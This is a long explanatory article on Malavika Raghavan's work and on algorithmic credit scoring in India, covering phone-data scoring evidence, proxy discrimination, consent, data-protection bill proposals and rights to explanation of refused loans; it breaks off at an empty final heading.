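# Malavika Raghavan on algorithmic credit scoring and automated lending decisions in India

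## Raghavan's work and how Indian lenders score people without a credit history

Malavika Raghavan is an Indian lawyer who studies what happens to people on low incomes when governments and financial firms rely on their personal data. One such use is credit scoring, which estimates how likely a borrower is to default and turns the estimate into a number or a decision. Indian lenders traditionally score people on how they repaid earlier loans. Since about 2016, some have also scored people with no such record, using data from their phones and payments. Some lending decisions are automated, meaning that software approves or refuses the loan with little or no human judgement.

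Raghavan came to this subject from wholesale finance. She qualified as a lawyer in India in 2008 and spent nearly six years at the law firm Allen & Overy in London, mostly on structured finance and bond issues. In the University of Michigan's *Malavika Raghavan* profile, she writes that she left in 2014 to learn how such work affected "the person on the street". After a public policy degree at Cambridge, she founded the Future of Finance Initiative in 2016 at Dvara Research, an Indian non-profit, in partnership with the Gates Foundation. She led it until 1 November 2020 and stayed on as an adviser. She later became a Senior Fellow at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, and a doctoral researcher in law at the London School of Economics (LSE). The LSE's *Malavika Raghavan* page lists her thesis topic as the digitalisation of welfare payments in India.

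The Initiative worked on disintermediation in finance (the loss of middlemen between customers and providers), the governance of public digital infrastructure, and the growing use of consumer data and analytics in finance, including credit scoring. The committee that drafted proposals for India's data protection law cited research she led, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Malavika Raghavan* profile, and relied on it mainly for the design and enforcement powers of a regulator. Her known signed writing treats scoring as one of several uses of personal data, and none of it is solely about credit algorithms. The positions Dvara issued under its own name while she led the team are not necessarily her personal views.

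### Why a bureau score fails new borrowers

A credit information company, or credit bureau, collects repayment records from lenders and sells scores and reports. India has four. The first, now called TransUnion CIBIL, dates from 2000, after the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, saw the need for one, according to *Bridging the credit gap*, a speech by an RBI deputy governor (Rao, 2025).

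A bureau score summarizes a person's past dealings with lenders. In the American FICO score, roughly 35% of the weight comes from payment history, 30% from amounts owed and 15% from the length of the credit history, according to *Cracking the Credit Code*, a report by Singhal and ElShazly (2026) for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm. Someone who has never borrowed has none of this information on file, so the bureau can't calculate a score. A cautious lender may therefore refuse the applicant, who then still has no credit history. Almost a quarter of monthly loan enquiries come from people with no credit history, according to a TransUnion CIBIL figure reported by the news site Context.

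Lenders can score people without a credit history by using alternative data, meaning any data other than loan repayment records. Examples include phone use, installed apps, digital payments and utility bills.

### From the app to the loan

*Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring for the Millennials* (Agarwal, Alok and colleagues, 2020) describes the data an Indian lender that works only through a mobile app collects when someone applies for a loan. The applicant uploads identity and address documents, bank statements and a salary slip, and gives the lender permission to read data from the phone. The app records which other apps are on the phone, how many contacts and calls it has, whether it runs Android or iOS, and whether the applicant logged in through Facebook or LinkedIn.

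Software next turns the raw data into variables that might relate to repayment. Singhal and ElShazly mention regular phone recharges and the age of a SIM card as stand-ins for a stable income. A model compares these variables with the outcomes of past loans and estimates the new applicant's chance of default. The lender then compares this estimate with a cut-off it has set. Many lenders keep a person involved at this point or add fixed rules, and banks often treat a score bought from another company as one input among several, so it is hard to tell how much the score affects the decision.

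Finally, the company behind the score may lend its own money or supply the score to a bank or a non-bank lender. The RBI regulates both kinds of lender.

Account aggregators are part of the first step. These companies, licensed by the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), pass a customer's financial data between institutions with the customer's consent, so a lender can receive bank records directly instead of asking for paper statements. The lender still does the scoring. The RBI issued the framework for account aggregators on 2 September 2016.

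While Raghavan headed the Initiative, she and a colleague, Anubhutie Singh, wrote about this system in *Building safe consumer data infrastructure in India*. They thought it saved lenders money, and cited a 2008 government committee's finding that transaction costs on small loans of up to ₹25,000 came to 12.95% of the loan at one bank and 8.62% at another. Borrowers would gain only if lenders passed the saving on or used the data to offer more suitable products. They also considered consent a necessary but insufficient protection, because people tend to overvalue an immediate benefit against a distant privacy risk, and a customer who must either accept the terms or go without the service has little real choice.

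### An invented example

A small formula shows how a score turns phone data into a refusal. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a lender knows two things about each applicant: whether they recharge their phone late (L is 1 if they do and 0 if they do not) and how many contacts they have stored (C). The lender calculates

z = −1.5 + 1.0L − 0.01C

and then

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

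The second line, known as the logistic function, converts any value of z into a probability between 0 and 1. Late recharges raise the estimated risk, and each extra contact lowers it slightly. The lender approves anyone whose estimated risk is below 10%.

For example, if two applicants both recharge on time, the lender approves the one with 150 contacts (z = −3.0, estimated risk 4.7%) and refuses the one with 50 (z = −2.0, estimated risk 11.9%). Under this formula, an applicant needs at least 70 contacts to be approved if they recharge on time, and at least 170 if they recharge late.

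Neither applicant has ever missed a loan payment. The refused one may simply have few contacts saved on their phone, and the lender will never find out whether that person would have repaid. The number of contacts may also be a proxy for another trait, such as sex. The researcher Tarunima Prabhakar raised contact counts in BusinessWorld when discussing why Indian credit scoring favours men.

### Evidence from one Indian lender

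Agarwal, Alok and colleagues ran an early and unusually large Indian test of whether phone data predict default. Their conference slides, *Fintech and Credit Scoring for the Millennial Generation* (2019), name the lender as CASHe. They obtained all 417,578 applications that CASHe received from February 2016 to November 2018, of which it approved 272,931. It lent ₹10,000 to ₹200,000 for at most 180 days. About 12% of the approved loans ended in default, though the rate fell to 3% for loans made in 2018, according to an earlier draft, *Fintech and Credit Scoring for the Millennials* (2019).

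The researchers fitted logistic models, of the same form as the invented one, to different sets of data and compared how well each separated defaulters from people who repaid. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

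| Borrowers | Data in the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| With complete phone data | Bureau score | 0.586 |
| | Phone data without detailed call logs | 0.608 |
| | Phone data and bureau score | 0.608 |
| With detailed call logs | Bureau score | 0.584 |
| | Call logs | 0.644 |
| | Call logs and other phone data | 0.662 |
| Without a bureau score | Age, salary, education and job | 0.550 |
| | Phone data | 0.583 |
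| | Both | 0.606 |

Without call logs, models using phone data ranked about two more pairs in every hundred correctly than the bureau score did. Adding call logs, which record how often and how long a person talks and to how many people, increased the difference to about eight. Even the better models ranked roughly a third of pairs wrongly.

The odds of default for iPhone owners were about half those for Android users, and people with a banking or investment app had odds about a third lower than people without one. The number of contacts mattered much less than in the invented formula. Defaulters had 828 contacts on average, and repayers had 847.

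Phone data ranked people without a bureau score about as well (0.583) as the bureau score ranked those who had one (0.586). But the patterns did not fully carry over between the two groups. Logging in through Facebook was associated with about 10% higher odds of default among borrowers with a score, but about 12% lower odds among those without one. A lender that trains its model on people with credit histories and applies it to people without them could get such signals backwards.

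Agarwal and colleagues tried that transfer with more flexible machine-learning methods and tested the models on about 3,300 borrowers without a score. Using a random forest, which averages many decision trees, they got an AUC of 0.738 from phone data and 0.769 from call logs. Borrower characteristics such as age, salary and job gave 0.752. Much of the information from the phone may therefore have been available from an ordinary application form.

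The comparison with bank records depends just as much on the method. For a subset of borrowers, the researchers had detailed data on income, spending and balances, the kind of information an account aggregator can carry. Call logs were far more useful than these records in the random forest (0.744 against 0.587), but the bank records did better in the logistic regression (0.576 against 0.492 for call logs, which is slightly worse than a coin toss). The study therefore gives no firm reason to prefer call logs to financial data, which are easier to connect with a person's ability to repay.

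In their boldest claim, Agarwal and colleagues estimated from phone and personal data that about 42% of refused applicants with a bureau score, and 36% of those without one, would have passed a 10% risk cut-off. From this they concluded that phone-based scoring could widen access to credit without increasing defaults. *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring* (Alok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022), the journal version, retains this conclusion.

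This part of the evidence is weak. The lender refused these applicants, possibly for reasons the data do not record, so nobody observed whether they would have repaid. Phone data on this group also seem to have been sparse. The sample sizes in the study's approval and default models suggest that fewer than 5,000 of the 144,647 refused applicants had complete records.

The borrowers were also better off than the people Raghavan's research is about. They were salaried, 32 years old on average, and earned about three times the median income per head. A street vendor without a salary slip could not have completed the application. The call-log result is also dated, because Google restricted apps' access to call records in 2019. *When Privacy Protects but Excludes* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of that change at a major Indian lender.

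### The scale of alternative scoring in 2026

This kind of scoring has since become an industry. Singhal and ElShazly mapped 448 firms worldwide that build credit scores from alternative data, 65 of them active in South Asia. Most of the 448 were less than ten years old. About 36% lent money directly, while 60% offered scoring and lending software to other institutions. The count uses public information from one point in time, so it probably misses small firms. The IFC did not test whether any of the models work.

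The firms reported using a different mix of data from what CASHe collected. About 82% used transaction data such as bank statements, wallet transfers and shop payments. Only about 20% listed phone metadata, which covers call patterns and installed apps, and fewer than 2% listed social media. Results from call logs and Facebook logins are therefore a poor guide to the typical scoring firm of 2026.

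Two Indian companies in the IFC report assess borrowers in different ways. Kaleidofin combines savings and digital wallet data with indicators such as access to sanitation and exposure to floods. More than 50 banks, microfinance institutions and other lenders use its systems, and its score has supported over 7.5 million loans. Only 12% of the borrowers were new to credit. Sub-K lends to women running very small businesses, and more than half of its borrowers were first-time borrowers. It conducts about 80% of its credit assessments by video and is piloting software that calculates a risk score from recorded conversations, including the borrower's emotional tone. These figures come from the companies.

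Technology-based lenders, or fintechs, now handle a large share of small loans in India. Rao put their share of personal loans under ₹100,000 at about 47% in the 2024 financial year, by number rather than value, though not all of these will have involved alternative data. In *Cross-Platform Digital Payments and Customer-Driven Data Sharing*, Alok, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied the launch of the Unified Payments Interface, India's instant payment system, which gave millions of people a verifiable digital record of their payments. Using data on all consumer loans issued, they found that both fintechs and banks lent more to customers who were new to credit or had low bureau scores.

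## Opacity, discrimination and misuse of data: the risks to borrowers

When lenders score people from personal data, a borrower may never learn which data led to a refusal. A model may also reject one group more often than another that repays just as well, and lenders, their agents or fraudsters may misuse the data. Raghavan has written mainly about misuse and about how little people know about where their data goes. No known text under her name covers discrimination by credit models, so the arguments below on that subject are other people's.

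### The 2017 interviews

The best evidence from Raghavan's team is *Privacy on the Line*, a set of interviews it carried out between September and November 2017. The team worked with the consulting firm Dalberg and the Consultative Group to Assist the Poor (CGAP), a global partnership for financial inclusion. Raghavan and two Dvara colleagues summarized the results in *Indians Don't Care About Privacy Of Personal Data, Right?*, an article in The Quint.

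The team spoke to 50 people, 30 men and 20 women, in Maharashtra, Delhi, Tamil Nadu and Uttarakhand, half of them in urban areas and half in rural ones. They used human-centred design, which combines in-depth interviews with observation. They looked for people with unusually strong needs, on the theory that others share those needs but find them harder to express. For example, someone who cannot read needs consent requests in speech, pictures or video, and the team found that people who could read preferred these too.

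One interviewee, a woman in an Uttarakhand village, counted her phone number among her most important information, along with her ration card and identity card. When the interviewers asked what price she would sell it for, she did not want money and would share it only with a guarantee against misuse.

Interviewees were surprised that companies could pass their data to third parties, and wanted to know when this happened. They were wary of sharing photos, messages and browsing histories even with their families. Some lenders have collected this kind of data. The lending app EarlySalary used texts, browsing history and information from Facebook and LinkedIn, according to a report by Rina Chandran for the news site Context.

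Many people recognised that they could not understand the terms on which companies shared their data. They wanted a visual form of consent that they could follow without help. Most had experienced fraud, often by callers pretending to be someone else, and did not know how to protect themselves or where to complain. They also saw bank and mobile network agents as common sources of data leaks.

Women were especially at risk of damage to their reputations, and protected themselves by, for example, not giving out phone numbers or photos. This caution could affect credit scoring, because a woman who rarely shares her number may also have fewer contacts on her phone.

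Interviewees wanted an easy way to complain and full compensation if a data breach harmed them. According to Dalberg, they wanted affordable redress with a human element. They also expected the law to protect their data automatically whenever anyone used it.

Fifty interviews can't show how common these views are in India, especially because the method involves seeking out unusual cases. The study covered personal data in general and did not examine scoring models. No participant had to give up a loan to keep their data private.

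### Consent and the price of privacy

Lenders usually justify using personal data by citing the borrower's consent. CGAP's *Data Protection and Financial Inclusion* gives several reasons why consent protects people poorly. In a Deloitte survey of 2,000 consumers, 91% accepted terms and conditions without reading them. Reading every privacy notice a person should read would take an estimated 76 working days. Even a careful reader usually faces the all-or-nothing choice that Raghavan and Singh described.

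Better notices may help a little. Some companies ask for consent in smaller pieces, just before they share the data. This sometimes makes people stop and think, but CGAP considered it unclear whether it changes their behaviour much. CGAP wanted the companies that collect data to take some of the responsibility for protecting it.

A borrower who understands exactly what data a lender collects still can't tell what a credit-scoring model will infer from it. CreditVidya, an Indian scoring firm, told Chandran that it shows users a clear screen stating what data it collects and why. It also said its algorithm draws on more than 10,000 data points. Nobody could weigh that many before applying for a loan, and a list of them would not show which ones lower the score.

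People may click through because they don't much care about privacy. CGAP tested this in Kenya by giving low-income customers a choice between two loans, one of which cost more but had stronger privacy protections. *Data Privacy Concerns Influence Financial Behaviors in India, Kenya* reports that 52% chose the more expensive loan. This result is hard to interpret, because people who chose carelessly would also split about equally.

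The Indian experiment gave a clearer result. CGAP worked with Eko, a company whose customers send cash to relatives through small shops. Customers could pay the usual fee or get ₹20 off if they shared data such as their phone number and location for marketing. The discount was about a third of the fee, which was about ₹60 on the median transfer of ₹4,000. Most customers refused it, both in a sample of 210 before the Covid-19 lockdowns and in one of 632 during them.

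More people accepted the discount during the lockdowns, perhaps partly because the second sample included northern India, where customers took it more often. But customers most often said they accepted because they needed the money, and one said that ₹20 would buy a kilo of vegetables. Customers who sent the smallest amounts were the least likely to accept, even though the discount saved them the largest share of their fee.

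CGAP concluded from six experiments in the two countries that customers will pay for privacy, which might lead companies to offer better protection voluntarily. That seems optimistic for borrowers in India. Eko's customers were sending money, and refusing the offer cost them ₹20, whereas an applicant who refuses a lender's terms can lose the whole loan. People also tend to apply for loans when they are short of money, which is when Eko's customers seemed readier to give up their data.

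### Refusals without reasons

Karnav Shah, who founded an Indian consumer rights non-profit, told Chandran that most of the complaints he received about digital lenders concerned misuse of data or harassment over missed payments. Others came from applicants rejected without explanation. He said borrowers at a traditional bank could talk to the manager or write to head office, but customers of these lenders had no one to turn to.

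Lenders say they keep their scoring methods secret to protect a competitive advantage. They could also argue that applicants would game a published formula. For example, under the invented formula in the previous section, someone with 50 contacts who recharges on time could get a loan by saving 20 more numbers. These are reasons not to publish a model, but they are less convincing as reasons to tell a refused applicant nothing, since a lender could give the main cause of one refusal without revealing the rest of the model.

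Secrecy also makes discrimination harder to detect. Shehnaz Ahmed of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think tank in Delhi, told Chandran that lenders could use models with thousands of inputs to hide discriminatory policies. A model can discriminate even if no one intends it to.

### Discrimination through proxies

Under the invented formula, applicants who recharge on time need at least 70 contacts to be approved. Suppose all applicants recharge on time and women repay as often as men, but 60% of women and only 20% of men have fewer than 70 contacts. The lender then approves 40% of women and 80% of men, even though sex is never an input.

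The formula also misestimates risk in this case. If a short contact list indicated the same higher risk for both sexes, women would default more often, because more of them have short lists. They don't, so either the number of contacts is unrelated to repayment or the relationship is different for women. A lender that does not record applicants' sex would miss the gap in approvals, and it could not discover the error from repayment data because it would have none for the women it refused.

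Tarunima Prabhakar, a research fellow at the think tank Carnegie India when Chandran interviewed her, made a similar argument about Indian lenders. Indian men have greater social mobility than women, she said, so a model that counts phone contacts would probably rate men as more creditworthy. Women could then face refusals or higher interest rates. She worried that lending apps might help men but not women to start small businesses, and so widen an existing imbalance of power.

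Prabhakar and Weber (2020), in *Financial Inclusion as a Fairness Criterion in Credit Risk Assessment*, argued that judgements about fairness in emerging economies should also consider what people must give up or risk to take part in a scoring system. On this view, equal approval rates might not be enough if women had to risk more than men to get a loan, for instance by giving a lender their contacts.

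There is little direct evidence from India. TransUnion CIBIL told Chandran that women made up about 28% of retail borrowers, up three percentage points from 2014, and had slightly higher average bureau scores than men. These figures don't show whether lenders discriminate against women, because they leave out women whose applications were refused. An industry group, the Fintech Association for Consumer Empowerment, said that regular audits check for discrimination by sex or religion, but Chandran's report doesn't include any audit results.

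Digital credit works for groups such as salaried workers in cities but leaves out people whose data is too sparse or complex for a model to score, according to the Center for Financial Inclusion's *Digital Credit Algorithms in India*, which looked at the country's more than 54 million interstate migrants. Less data could make it even harder for these migrants to get credit.

### When a lender lost its call records

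The best Indian evidence on the drawbacks of restricting data is *When Privacy Protects but Excludes*, in which Agarwal and colleagues studied a large app lender that lost access to borrowers' call records.

The lender had used these records to collect debts. It sorted each borrower's contacts into close family, extended family, colleagues and friends. Its agents could call these contacts if the borrower fell behind, and the threat of this was often enough to make borrowers repay. The researchers call this "social collateral", because the borrower's relationships took the place of property that a lender could seize. It was close to the harm that women like those interviewed in 2017 feared.

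At this lender, borrowers with more contacts defaulted less, and the lender recovered more from them when they did default. Part of that pattern may reflect how many people the lender could call rather than how reliable the borrower was.

From 1 January 2019, Google barred Android apps in its Play Store from collecting call records. About 92% of the lender's applicants used Android. The researchers compared how outcomes changed for these applicants and for iPhone users, whom the rule did not affect, among people in the same postal area who wanted a loan for the same purpose in the same month. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference between the two groups' changes is the effect of the rule. Their trends had been similar over the previous six months.

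Applications from Android users rose by 25.6% relative to those from iPhone users, which suggests that the demand for call records had been putting people off. But Android users' chance of approval fell by 16.4 percentage points, a quarter of the average approval rate of 66%. Default rates did not change significantly. Interest rates, which averaged 39.5% a year, rose by less than 0.4 points. The lender became more selective because it could no longer put the same pressure on borrowers after lending.

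The researchers then compared groups of Android applicants with one another. People new to the lender lost the most.

| Android applicants | Compared with | Extra fall in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| New to the lender | Existing customers | 10.6 points |
| From historically marginalised castes and tribes | General-caste applicants | 8.6 points |
| Younger than the median | Older applicants | 8.4 points |
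| Income below the median | Higher-income applicants | 7.0 points |
| Women | Men | Generally not significant |
| Bureau score below 680 | Higher scores | No difference |

The result for women is only weak evidence against Prabhakar's argument. If data about contacts had been holding women back, they should have gained relative to men once it was no longer available, and they did not. But the lender indicated to the researchers that it had not used such data to choose borrowers. If so, the change could not test her argument. The paper is not quite consistent on this point, since it also refers to a call-record component in the approval algorithm. Also, only about 10% of applicants were women.

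Some of the people turned away did not find credit elsewhere. After the change, Android applicants were 2.2 percentage points less likely to obtain any formal credit within four years, against an average of 43%. This figure covers all Android applicants, though only 16.4% of them lost an approval. For those whose approval depended on the rule, the researchers estimated that getting the loan raised the chance of later formal credit by 13.7 points. More credit is not always a benefit, however. About a fifth of this lender's borrowers defaulted, and bureau records do not show whether later loans left people better off.

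To estimate the overall gains and losses, the researchers modelled how people decide to apply and how the lender decides whom to approve. In the model, the lender's profits fell by 15%. Extra applications added 4.8%, while refusals took away 8.4% and lower profits per loan another 11.5%. Borrowers as a whole gained 0.53%, because they valued the added privacy, at 14.3% of a month's income, more than the loans they lost.

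These estimates are fragile. The model treats any rise in applications not explained by loan terms as the value of privacy, and it assumes that value is the same for everyone, including people who were more likely to be refused. UCLA Anderson Review's *Privacy Comes at a Cost for Fintech Borrowers*, which seems to summarize another version of the study, reports effects in the same direction but of different sizes, with a profit loss of 20% to 23% and a privacy value of 20.8% to 36.3% of monthly income.

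The simpler results also vary with the method. Among Android users alone, in the days around the change, applications rose by 3.2% to 5.7%, far less than 25.6%, and approvals fell by 25 to 28 percentage points. The approval rate dropped from 95.6% to 40.5% in the data behind the model. In the comparison with iPhone users, the loss of call records accounts for only about 16 points, so the lender may also have been tightening its standards for other reasons. Some of the losses in the table could come from that tightening, because they are based on Android users alone.

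Even with these doubts, the study is good evidence that taking data away from a lender can shut out people the lender knows little about. It is weaker evidence against limits on data in general, because this lender lost a way to pressure borrowers through their families and colleagues. Losing data that it used only for scoring might have had a different effect.

Giving people control over their data may also have different effects from a ban. *Privacy Regulation and Fintech Lending* examines a California privacy law that gave people this control. After the law took effect, fintechs' interest rates and default rates fell relative to those of other lenders, but fintechs also refused more applicants.

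A ban on one source of data may shift the problem to another. The Wire's *Between Lenders' Access to Phone Data and Digital Privacy* reports that after the RBI restricted access to phone data, some lenders began using payments in borrowers' bank statements to track their locations and recover loans. The article favours rules against misuse that apply whatever the source of the data.

The call-record study does not cover explanation or redress. Google's rule changed what data the lender could see, but did not require the lender to give refused applicants a reason or a way to correct mistakes. A lender under such a requirement could keep its data, so the fall in approvals after 2019 does not show how the requirement would affect lending.

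## Proposals for explanation, redress and fair treatment

None of Raghavan's known writings proposes a rule specifically requiring lenders to explain refusals or correct mistakes. Her team's closest proposals concern general data protection law and would have covered lenders along with everyone else who handles personal data.

### Dvara's comments on the 2019 bill

The Indian government introduced the Personal Data Protection Bill in December 2019, and a joint committee of both houses of parliament then examined it. Dvara Research's 65-page *Comments to the Joint Parliamentary Committee (JPC)* are dated 3 March 2020. Dvara Research is the listed author and no individual is named, though Raghavan still led the team at the time.

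Dvara wanted stronger protections for users. It feared that changes to the planned Data Protection Authority would make the regulator less independent and less effective, and that the state's powers and exemptions would severely limit the law. It asked for an overarching obligation to process data fairly and reasonably, and for rights and duties not to depend on "harm". It also wanted parliament to drop the provisions on sharing non-personal data, meaning data that does not identify anyone, and to add transitional provisions so that people knew how the law would take effect.

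None of the seven is specifically about automated decisions. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Legislative Brief*, the bill itself let people confirm whether a company had processed their data, correct it, have it erased once the company no longer needed it, and restrict its further disclosure. A borrower could use these rights to fix a wrong salary figure. But correction would not help the refused applicant in the invented example, who does have 50 contacts.

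### Fairness as a duty

The duty of fairness came from an earlier draft of the bill, written in 2018 by a committee under the retired Supreme Court judge B. N. Srikrishna. Anyone who processed personal data would have owed the person concerned a duty to do so fairly and reasonably, in a way that respected their privacy. According to Sinha and Hickok (2018), *The Srikrishna Committee Data Protection Bill and Artificial Intelligence in India*, the committee reasoned that companies have more power than the people whose data they hold and should act in those people's best interests, and that some processing is legal but still unfair. It also hoped the duty would build trust.

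The 2019 bill kept the phrase but placed it in a clause on the purposes of processing. Dvara wanted an overarching obligation on both data fiduciaries and data processors, which are firms that handle data on a fiduciary's behalf. Including processors matters in lending because most of the scoring firms in the IFC's survey supply scores or software to other institutions, and some may count as processors. If only the lender owed the duty, a scoring firm could design an unfair model and only the lender would be responsible for it.

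A duty of fairness would apply even after a borrower had consented. Suppose a borrower lets an app read their contacts, and the lender later calls those contacts to embarrass the borrower into paying. The lender could point to the consent, but a regulator could still ask whether this was a reasonable use of the data.

The duty's weakness is that it is vague. It is easy to call the lender in the invented example unfair, since it approves 80% of men and 40% of women who repay equally well, but harder to say what fairness requires when a variable predicts default but mostly excludes poor people. A lender also earns money from its borrowers, so it can't act purely in their interests. Without codes of practice or decided cases, lenders would have to guess what the duty meant, and cautious ones might avoid applicants with unusual data.

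### Rights that do not depend on harm

The Srikrishna draft defined harm broadly enough that a refused loan could count. According to Sinha and Hickok, the definition covered financial loss, loss of reputation, discriminatory treatment and the denial of a service because of "an evaluative decision" about a person.

The 2019 bill relied too heavily on the term "harm". A company had to report a data breach to the regulator only if it thought harm was likely. The regulator then decided whether to tell the people affected, a design that Penn Law's *India's Data Protection Bill 2019* criticised for creating obstacles for them. The bill also let people complain about a violation only if it had harmed them or was likely to.

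If an app copies an applicant's contact list without permission and then approves the loan, the applicant may struggle to show likely harm because nothing bad has happened yet. If collection agents later call the applicant's relatives, the harm is obvious but too late to prevent. A refused applicant may know that the app took data unlawfully and still be unable to show that this data caused the refusal, because only the lender knows how the score works. If rights did not depend on harm, either applicant could complain on the basis of the violation alone.

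A harm test keeps trivial cases away from a regulator with few staff and spares people frequent notices about minor breaches. But a regulator can deal with the most harmful cases first without denying everyone else the right to complain. Proof of harm makes more sense for compensation, since someone has to decide how much the person lost.

### Safeguards beyond consent

The proposals published under Raghavan's name are about account aggregators. In a post that Tech Law Forum's *Blog Series* dates to 30 December 2019, Raghavan and Singh wrote that the system needed accountability and access controls that did not depend on consent. Such an access control might, for example, stop a lender from drawing five years of bank records for a two-month loan, even if the borrower had agreed.

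They also wanted consent screens that worked on basic phones, since many Indians had no smartphone or reliable internet. They drew on India's earlier public data systems to warn that designers should plan for data being stolen, misused or wrongly recorded. In a second post, they compared the aggregators' technical standards with the seven principles of Privacy by Design, an approach that builds privacy into a system from the start.

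Later standards have addressed part of this. According to Sahamati, the industry body for account aggregators, both the aggregators and the firms that receive data through their apps must now follow common standards for customer protection and security, which are meant to make every consent informed and secure. But a borrower would not learn from them how a lender used the bank records in deciding to refuse a loan.

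No known text under Raghavan's name covers safeguards in the public credit registry, a central database of loans that the RBI proposed in 2018.

### Why the Srikrishna committee left out a right against automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already let people refuse to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it had legal or similarly significant effects on them. PRS Legislative Research's *Report Summary on A Free and Fair Digital Economy* shows that the committee discussed a right to object to such decisions. However, the committee's bill included neither that right nor a duty to inform people about the logic of a decision.

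Sinha and Hickok describe this silence as intentional. The committee thought that companies making automated decisions about people should have processes to "weed out" discrimination, and that anyone who still suffered discrimination could go to court. The bill would have required companies with risky or large-scale processing to assess possible harm beforehand, keep records and undergo audits. The regulator could then have restricted or stopped the processing.

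The committee had a good argument for dealing with bias at the company level. In the invented example, a refused woman sees only her own refusal, so she can't detect the gap between 40% and 80% without comparing all the applications. A right to opt out also adds less protection than it seems to, because the GDPR makes exceptions where the person has explicitly consented or where the decision is necessary for a contract, and a lender can often rely on one of them.

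The argument is much weaker for errors about individuals. An audit of 100,000 applications might show that a model works well on average without revealing its error about an applicant who has few contacts because they bought a new phone last week. Only that applicant can supply that fact, and they will not know it matters unless the lender tells them.

Borrowers cannot realistically rely on the courts instead of a right to an explanation. Someone refused a loan of ₹10,000 is unlikely to pay a lawyer to find out whether the model discriminated, and without an explanation they may have no reason to suspect it. An article in Asia Times accused the committee of "passing the buck" by concluding that large-scale processing was not best dealt with at the individual level. The accusation seems half right, because company audits and individual explanations catch different mistakes, and the committee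 gave no good reason to choose between them.

### What a refused applicant could learn

In the invented example, the lender refuses the applicant with 50 contacts because their estimated risk of 11.9% is above its 10% limit. The lender could give a useful explanation in two sentences: "We refused your application because you have 50 contacts saved on your phone. We would have approved it if you had 70."

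A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. The lender can find such a change by altering one input at a time and rerunning the formula. The applicant needs no mathematics to understand the explanation, and if it mentions their contacts, they could reasonably ask why a lender considers those at all.

Other applicants to the same lender show why even this simple method needs care.

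| Phone recharges | Contacts | Estimated risk | What would have led to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 50 | 11.9% | 70 contacts |
| Late | 150 | 11.9% | Recharging on time, or having 170 contacts |
| Late | 50 | 26.9% | Recharging on time and having 70 contacts, or having 170 contacts |

The applicant with 150 contacts could get the loan in either of two ways, so the lender has to choose which to mention. It should probably name the late recharges, which are at least loosely related to managing money. For the last applicant, naming only the late recharges would be misleading. They might recharge on time for months, apply again and still be refused, because their risk would have fallen only to 11.9%.

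Real models are harder to explain than this one. CreditVidya's algorithm, for example, uses 10,000 data points and could have thousands of counterfactuals, many of them absurd. Sinha and Hickok mention one method for such cases, Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME). It makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results to estimate which inputs matter most for similar applications. The formula is an approximation, so a lender should check any advice based on it by running the application with the suggested changes through the real model.

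### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what a legal right to an explanation requires. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed the customer, by automated means, as not creditworthy. The customer asked the agency for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR guarantees in such cases.

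The court ruled that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. By that standard, the formula for z would not be an adequate explanation, but the sentence about 70 contacts probably would be if it also made clear which other data the lender had used.

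This right applies only to automated decisions, so a lender might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The court had made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

The GDPR also lets people ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, as the World Bank's *Screening and approving customer* notes. LiveLaw's *Towards Rights-Based AI Framework In India* calls for similar rights in Indian banking, including explanations in a language and format the person understands. It cites Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a separate right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions.

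Human review helps only if the reviewer can consider new information. An employee who reruns the formula with the same 50 contacts will get 11.9% again, but one who can look at bank statements, or accept that the applicant has just changed phones, might decide differently. Such reviews would cost money, perhaps too much for the smallest loans. A lender could limit the cost by reviewing only cases where the applicant disputes a fact or supplies new evidence.

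### Trade secrets, gaming and useless explanations

Lenders object that explanations would reveal their trade secrets. That is true in the invented example because the model has only two inputs. If one applicant learns that they needed 70 contacts, and another, who recharges late, learns that they needed 170, a competitor who saw both letters could work out exactly whom the lender approves. To copy a model with hundreds of inputs that affect one another, a competitor would need a very large number of letters, and the lender could make copying harder by leaving out the estimated risk.

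When a company has a genuine claim to secrecy, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires it to give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. Under the ruling, national law cannot deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and the United States still has a large credit-scoring industry.

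A more serious objection is that applicants could game the score. If many padded their contact lists to reach 70, the number of contacts would stop predicting repayment, and the lender might approve fewer people without credit histories. The lender could tell applicants that the main reason was too few contacts, without giving the threshold. This would make cheating a little harder but leave honest applicants unsure what to do.

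How much gaming matters depends on the variable. Borrowers can easily add contacts, but would find it hard to fake six months of income in a bank account. If they respond to an explanation by saving regularly or paying bills on time, the lender may even gain. Lenders also seem to lose little useful information if they can't rely on contact counts, because defaulters at CASHe had almost as many contacts as people who repaid.

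Some explanations give borrowers a reason they can't act on. Kaleidofin's assessments, for example, include exposure to floods, and few people can move house to get a small loan. The explanation could still show that the lender had the wrong address, or save the person from paying for repeated applications. If many people in one district received the same reason, a consumer group or regulator could ask whether the lender was treating the district fairly. But if the address is correct, the explanation doesn't help the borrower get the loan, and any remedy has to come from rules about which variables lenders may use.

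An explanation can also be useless because of its form. The people in the 2017 interviews preferred speech and pictures to text, so a long English email would be of little use to many of them. A recorded message in the borrower's own language might work better. There is little evidence yet on how often Indian borrowers would use explanations, or whether those who did would get better loans.

### Supervision and enforcement

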